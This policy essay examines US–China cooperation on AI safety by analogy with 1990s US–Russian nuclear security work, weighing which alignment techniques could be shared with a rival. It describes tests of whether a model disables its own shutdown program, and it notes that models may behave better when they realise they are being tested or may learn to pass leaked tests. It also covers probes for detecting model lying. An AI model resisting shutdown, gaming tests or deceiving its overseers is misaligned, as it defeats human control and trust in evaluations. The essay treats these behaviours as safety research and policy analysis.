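
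### What the two governments say they fear

Russian weapons officials asked for help in 1991, although the intelligence service was suspicious. China has begun to describe loss of control of AI as a serious danger, though it has not asked the United States to solve its alignment problem.

The clearest statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone. The essay comes close to accepting the first two premises of the argument for cooperation.

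How far it speaks for the government is less clear. *Qiushi*'s website, 求是网, republished the passage eleven days later in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He also notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. There is other evidence of official concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. According to Thorbecke, a safety framework released by Beijing warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress.

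The American position changed from one week to the next. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. The next day, President Trump said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports.

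On 26 September, just after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump compared such fears to hoaxes. He also ruled out joint work with Beijing, saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Yet hours earlier the White House had announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

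By 20 November, after another meeting with Xi, Trump was saying that the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting.

The American and Chinese governments both now say that AI carries dangers they should discuss. In the public record reviewed here, the only plain warning that AI itself might escape control appears in a Chinese party journal. American officials have talked mostly about incidents, military decisions and access by outsiders. Congress acted in 1991 even though President Bush was also lukewarm, but Bush never called the danger a hoax, and he was not racing the Soviet Union to build more of the weapons that Congress wanted to secure.

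### Acceptance and use

Even a rival that fears the danger may turn down help. Qing Yuan blames repeated export controls by "certain countries", evidently the United States, for destroying trust and blocking joint work on assessing risks. The columnist in Jewish World Review thinks it is harder to convince Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back than to convince China that the risks are real. Hatz's review describes a precedent for that suspicion. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

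China does seem interested in some kinds of safety technology. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), another extract from the essay, calls for countries to develop and openly share tools for trustworthy AI and for identifying risks, and for AI always to remain under human control. But it recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. American and Russian scientists also started with something easier, joint physics experiments. Those experiments brought together the people who later worked on plutonium, whereas cooperation on flood warnings might never involve anyone who trains a frontier model.

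A recipient may accept a technique but not use it, as with the empty plutonium store at Mayak. China's leading developers also publish the weights of many of their best models (the files needed to run them). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that users can modify such models without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. A Chinese company could adopt an American technique in good faith, and someone else could remove it from the published model a week later. The technique would still protect the company's own use of the model, including during the risky period before release.

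On this premise, China has one advantage over Minatom. Admitting that uranium might be missing embarrassed the ministry and threatened its budget. An AI company has commercial reasons to want a model that obeys it, so nobody should have to persuade the company to use an alignment technique that works and costs little.

### Private companies hold the knowledge

The American nuclear laboratories worked for the government, so when Charles Curtis approved their plan in 1994, he could also find the money for it. No official in Washington has that kind of authority over alignment research. Much of the best knowledge of it belongs to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with one another as well as with China.

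The government can more easily stop these companies from sharing than make them share. MacCarthy and Schonander report that on 12 June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but continued to limit Mythos to approved American users. On safety, it has relied more on persuasion. On 29 September it announced a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

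Companies can also refuse on their own. Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to an earlier Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed governments. His refusal shows that a company can settle a question of national security before diplomats discuss it, though he might still share a safety test, since the think tank had asked for a powerful model.

Private ownership also has an advantage, since a company can publish a safety method without the agreement between two defence ministries that every WSSX project required. Thorbecke wants direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. These would resemble the lab-to-lab contracts, except that no government employer would pay for the work, and shareholders might question why the company is helping a competitor.

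### Should cooperation start with misuse?

A historical study from 2025 recommends that the United States and China first work on preventing catastrophic misuse of AI and leave loss of control until later. It bases this on a comparison of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, the INTELSAT consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, and the making of international encryption standards. In these cases, cooperation against third parties, such as terrorists, tended to succeed more often than cooperation to reduce the danger of nuclear escalation between great powers. The study also predicts that cooperation will be easier when one country is far ahead and when the work concerns models behind the frontier.

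This advice makes political sense because two governments can oppose terrorists without admitting any fault in their own laboratories. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Misuse is also already happening. Qing Yuan says criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and electricity systems in several cities around the world.

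The history gives less support to the order of work. The study rests on a few cases, counts an exchange as successful if it met its stated aims without leaking secrets, and makes no strong claim about what would have happened otherwise. More importantly, nuclear escalation sets two governments against each other, whereas neither government wants to lose control of its own AI. The closer nuclear parallels are accidents and unauthorized use, and the United States did cooperate with Moscow on those, first by describing PALs and later through WSSX. But a shared threat does not guarantee cooperation. NTI reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–Chinese work on nuclear security, even though nuclear terrorism is about as clear a third-party threat as exists.

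Misuse can be a riskier subject to discuss than loss of control. To test whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, an expert has to describe a good attack, and RAND warns that a developer could use such a test to train a model in the same skill. A test of whether a model obeys an instruction to stop may reveal less.

The best answer to the study is Sheehan's argument that the two countries do not have to choose. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would share some warnings and methods. He lists tests for models that evade human control alongside tests for models that can discover new pathogens. Since neither side would be trading concessions, neither would need to trust the other's promises. The Americans could judge from the quality of the discussion whether their Chinese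 counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, much as Hecker judged his Russian hosts in 1992 by their silence when he asked about plutonium.

Sheehan's approach offers no assurance that the rival will act on what it learns, and he admits that it may not be enough. But it allows work on loss of control to start before cooperation on misuse has built up trust. WSSX was signed two years after the first Russian request, and most of the useful work came after that. In two years, AI companies in both countries will have trained several more generations of models.

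## Which alignment techniques could be shared with a rival, and how

Under Sheehan's approach, American and Chinese experts would share some methods without trading concessions, but they would still have to choose which ones. The nuclear cases show three ways to share safety technology: describing it openly, as with the early coded locks; demonstrating a working system, as at the Kurchatov Institute; and engineering it jointly with negative guidance, as in the work on monitoring warheads.

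How best to share an alignment technique depends on what the giver has to hand over, how much tacit knowledge the recipient needs, and how much more powerful the technique would make the recipient's models.

### Which fields look safest

The fullest attempt to rank the options comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identify four ways in which safety research with a rival could backfire:

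- It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, researchers who want to model an AI attack on a country's computer networks may need to know how those networks work.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

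They then rate four fields of research against these risks. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

| Field | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
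|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals, though they do not rule out the other two fields. The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of each field. Protocols may score so well partly because writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows.

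The four fields also leave out the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as improving both safety and performance, but they do not rate it or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The ratings therefore give some guidance on sharing tests, but none on sharing the techniques a rival would most want.

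RAND is more cautious and prefers to avoid technical subjects altogether. It suggests discussing how organizations manage risk, which model abilities should cause alarm, and how to run a safety institute. Americans could learn something from such talks, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. But even well-designed incident reporting does not make a model easier to control. If neither country knows how to keep advanced AI under control, a purely procedural exchange leaves the main problem unsolved.

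Sheehan accepts technical exchange if a technique makes models much safer and barely more capable, such as one that makes them 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where direct exchange looks too risky, he suggests the two sides talk in broader terms about how they test. His criterion accounts for the capability a rival would gain but not for the risk of leaking secrets, which can matter more for some techniques.

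### A published training method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works in three steps. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

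An American company could share the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback by handing over only a paper and perhaps some code. A competent team can reproduce the method from the description. The team would still have to work out how to instruct the people who compare the model's answers, and how to notice when the model has learned to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not actually like. A well-funded Chinese company can acquire this tacit knowledge through its own trials.

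The method adds a lot of capability, but Chinese developers can already read about it, so explaining it again adds almost nothing. Describing it openly is the right way to share it, as it was for the early locks.

A company faces a harder choice with a method it has not yet published. Publishing it would help everyone, including the company's American competitors, while a private briefing would help one Chinese company catch up with all of them. Publication would therefore change the balance between the United States and China less, but the company can't undo it, and criminals and other governments will read the paper too.

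### Tests for a model that resists control

Suppose an American laboratory has built 200 simulated tasks to test whether a model stays under control. In one, the model is repairing a company's software, which includes the program that would shut the model down. An operator orders the model to stop, and the test records whether it stops, carries on or disables the shutdown program.

The laboratory would have to hand over some scenarios, the simulated company, the scoring software and advice on reading the results. It should not hand over or publish all 200 tasks. If the tasks got into training data, a model could learn to pass them without becoming safer. Bucknall and colleagues mention a similar concern about ordinary benchmarks, where overlap between training and test data inflates scores. A few samples and a clear method would let Chinese engineers write their own scenarios, which American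 companies would not have seen either.

Writing good scenarios takes some tacit knowledge. The simulated company has to be convincing, because a model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than usual. Testers also have to know how to bring out the worst a model can do, and this knowledge is the most likely to help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Developers later built it into the standing instructions of some models.

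Sharing some tests is much riskier than sharing others. RAND warns that a hacking test could help train a model to hack better. A developer who trains a model to pass an obedience test gets a more obedient model. An American laboratory with both kinds of test should share only the obedience tests.

A demonstration suits this technique best. American and Chinese experts could run the sample tests together on a Chinese model whose weights are already public, so neither country would have to reveal a secret model. They should also test an American model with public weights. Russia rejected the "quick fix" of 1994 partly because it would have had to expose its failings, and a Chinese company would likewise object to being the only one that might fail in front of foreigners.

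Chinese developers could then run their own versions at home on unreleased models. Americans would have to take their word for the results, much as they accepted photographs and certificates from the most secret Russian buildings. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure testing environments that can keep the test questions private. A more developed version might work like the information barrier at Los Alamos and show an outsider whether a model passed without revealing the model. The tests can be shared before such a system exists, because a company that runs them honestly for its own benefit becomes safer whether or not Americans can check the results.

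### A tool that reads one model

A model's internal activity is a very large set of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers while the model answers honestly, and again while it follows an instruction to lie. They then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of recording apart. If the probe works, developers can keep it running to flag activity that looks like lying.

A probe works only with the model that researchers fitted it to. An American company's probe might rely heavily on the 5,000th number in its model's activations because that number tends to rise during a lie, but in a Chinese model the 5,000th number may respond to punctuation. By itself, the finished probe is therefore useless to a Chinese company, and the American company would not send its model too.

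The Chinese company needs the skill to fit its own probe, and much of that skill is tacit. Its researchers have to choose which parts of the network to record and which lies to use as examples. They also have to check that the probe detects lying and not just the wording of the instruction to lie. A probe that detects only the wording would do very well in laboratory tests but miss every lie the model told without being instructed to.

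The capability this adds is hard to predict. RAND points out that this kind of research has inspired designs for more efficient models in a few cases. Those designs did not make the models safer, but they would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Discussing a secret model's internal activity in detail could also reveal something about how its developer built it.

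Joint engineering is the closest fit for sharing probes. American and Chinese researchers could learn to build probes together on an openly published model, then train their own on models they keep secret. If a Chinese researcher later ran into trouble, an American could warn him that probes trained on one kind of lie tend to miss others, without saying which probes the American company uses. If Ding is right that such exchanges need long prior contact, probes will take the longest to share.

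### Comparing the benefit with the costs

A simple rule combines these considerations: share a technique when the harm it would avoid exceeds the cost of the rival's added capability plus the cost of leaked secrets. The figures below are all invented. They show how an official might apply the rule to sharing the obedience tests with one leading Chinese company, looking two years ahead:

- A serious loss of control at the company would cost Americans $500 billion.
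- Without the tests, the chance of such a failure is 2 percent.
- The tests would prevent a quarter of these failures if the company used them.
- The chance that the company would use them is 40 percent.
- The company's added capability would cost the United States $300 million.
- The expected cost of leaked secrets is $200 million.

The harm avoided is $500 billion × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 = $1 billion. The costs add up to $500 million, so the official should share the tests, for a net benefit of $500 million. The next table changes one estimate at a time, using ranges that are also invented.

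| Estimate | Starting value | Range | Net benefit at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure | 2% | 0.1% to 10% | −$450 million to +$4.5 billion |
| Damage to Americans | $500 billion | $100 billion to $2 trillion | −$300 million to +$3.5 billion |
| Share of failures prevented | 25% | 5% to 50% | −$300 million to +$1.5 billion |
| Chance the company uses the tests | 40% | 10% to 80% | −$250 million to +$1.5 billion |
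| Cost of added capability | $300 million | $100 million to $1 billion | +$700 million to −$200 million |
| Cost of leaked secrets | $200 million | $50 million to $600 million | +$650 million to +$100 million |

Here, the official should share the tests if the chance of a serious failure is above 1 percent and keep them if it is below. Informed people disagree about this estimate more than any other, so it has the widest range. Two officials could agree completely about Chinese competition and still reach opposite conclusions if one of them thinks loss of control is a hoax.

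Negotiators can do little to change that estimate, but they can raise the chance that the company will use what it receives. With the other figures unchanged, sharing is worthwhile if that chance is above 20 percent. In the nuclear work, Russian engineers built much of the equipment themselves, which gave them a reason to want it. Chinese engineers would probably also be more willing to run scenarios they had written themselves than a finished product from California.

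Under this rule, the prospect of rediscovery can weaken the case for sharing. Suppose the Chinese company would have invented the same tests in six months anyway. Sharing would then protect Americans for only a quarter of the two years, so if the risk is spread evenly, the harm avoided falls to $250 million. The cost of added capability falls in the same way, to $75 million, but the cost of leaks stays at $200 million because a leaked secret can't be taken back. The total cost is now $275 million, so sharing is no longer quite worth it. People who favor sharing often say that China will soon discover these techniques for itself. That makes the loss of an American lead less important, but it also makes the help less valuable and does not reduce the damage from leaks.

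Someone who believes that loss of control could kill everyone would put the damage far above $500 billion, but would still have reason to oppose Americans sharing every technique that works. Extra capability could then also do far more harm, because a more capable rival might bring the catastrophe closer. The technique would have to make the rival's models safer faster than it made them more powerful.

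### Does any technical exchange help a competitor?

Critics of sharing would say the figure for added capability is too small, because a more reliable model is also a better product. They can point out that the competition is close. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Stanford index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on users' preferences. With that lead, the American model would win only about 55 percent of direct comparisons, so a modest improvement could close the gap.

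The critics are also right that a meeting can reveal more than its agenda suggests. An engineer who explains a test may disclose what his company worries about, which approaches it has dropped and who its best people are. The familiarity that helped the American laboratories in Russia could also help an intelligence service. An American AI company may have more to lose than those laboratories did, because Russian weapons scientists already knew as much as the Americans.

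They can also point to China's record. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the prospects for AI talks, recalls that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets. The agreement was short-lived and nobody could enforce it. Huxiu reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distilling" American technology, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Kimmel adds that drawn-out talks may suit Beijing because they delay any change to the status quo. When President Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may partly mean secure against foreigners.

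These objections are strong against sharing unpublished training methods or tests of hacking skill, but much weaker against sharing tests of obedience. The accusation of distillation even weakens the case against sharing obedience tests, because a company that can learn from an American model's output can gain capability faster that way than from a workshop on whether models stop when told to. Export controls on chips would also stay in place. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, as saying that these controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

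The United States can also learn from the exchange. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sound reply to critics at home, but Primakov and the FSB feared that American visitors would gain exactly this kind of insight into Russia. If American officials describe safety talks mainly as a way to collect intelligence, Chinese security officials will have good reason to stop them.

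### Who could do the laboratories' work

Private companies hold the best knowledge of alignment, but they have little reason to teach a Chinese competitor. Government testing institutes have less of a conflict of interest. The US and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, which set a precedent for two governments examining a private company's model together, though between close allies. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to RAND, China had no single official counterpart to these institutes as of January 2025, but several Chinese institutions were doing similar work.

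University researchers have the most practice working together. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers with each other than scientists from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Universities lack access to the most advanced secret models, but they would not need it to build probes on an open model.

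Universities could do the joint work on interpretability, and government institutes could run the demonstrations with experts on loan from companies. Companies would then contribute knowledge without dealing directly with a competitor, and officials could stop work on a subject that became too sensitive. An umbrella contract could settle in advance who may publish the results and who pays if something leaks.

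Officials would also have to choose the right people for any talks. In May 2024 the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to political and trade complaints. They recommend that both countries pair senior officials with specialists.

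### What American export law allows

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on exporting civilian technology with military uses. They have long excluded most technology and software that its owner has published without restrictions. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. An American company can therefore usually publish a training method without a licence, and an American professor can study an open model with a Chinese colleague if they are free to publish what they find.

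Unpublished company know-how has no such exemption. Telling a Chinese engineer about it counts as an export, even in California. Many exports need no licence, depending on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Academics may also have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues note that few of these procedures deal with the particular risks of AI safety research.

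The law therefore favors describing techniques openly. It makes warnings about failed methods harder to share, because an engineer who tells a Chinese colleague that a method failed in his company's private trials may be exporting unpublished technology. The government can also change the rules suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. If Washington wanted joint engineering, a general authorization listing the permitted subjects would help, because engineers would know before a meeting what they could discuss without consulting a lawyer.

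### Where the talks stand

The US and China agreed to hold official talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. At trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, the US proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI part of that meeting the two countries' first dialogue on the subject under their trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

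Six days later both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), China's foreign ministry presented the dialogue as an addition to its existing policy that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI.

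The channel might help with mistakes like a recent one by an American intelligence analyst. According to Huxiu, CNN reported that in the spring of 2026 the analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The mistake came from careless use of an unreliable model rather than a loss of control, but it could have caused a clash between the two navies.

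The channel may not work in a crisis. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

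On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent went beyond incident reports and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Demonstrating obedience tests would fit that description well. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) likewise proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a system.

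Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Neither Bessent's remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. Competition continued, and in the week of the summit the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

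Unofficial talks are further along. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 dialogues between Chinese and Western experts. He also asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, nuclear risk, terrorists and other non-state actors, biosecurity, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction ranked highest.

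Kimmel's poll covered only thirteen people, chosen largely from one man's contacts, but it suggests that the subjects governments find easiest to agree on may be some of the hardest for their experts to discuss in detail. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for dangerous biological or chemical knowledge among the most likely to expose secrets. Tests of whether a model stops when told to would reveal less, but loss of control was not among the leading subjects in the poll. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
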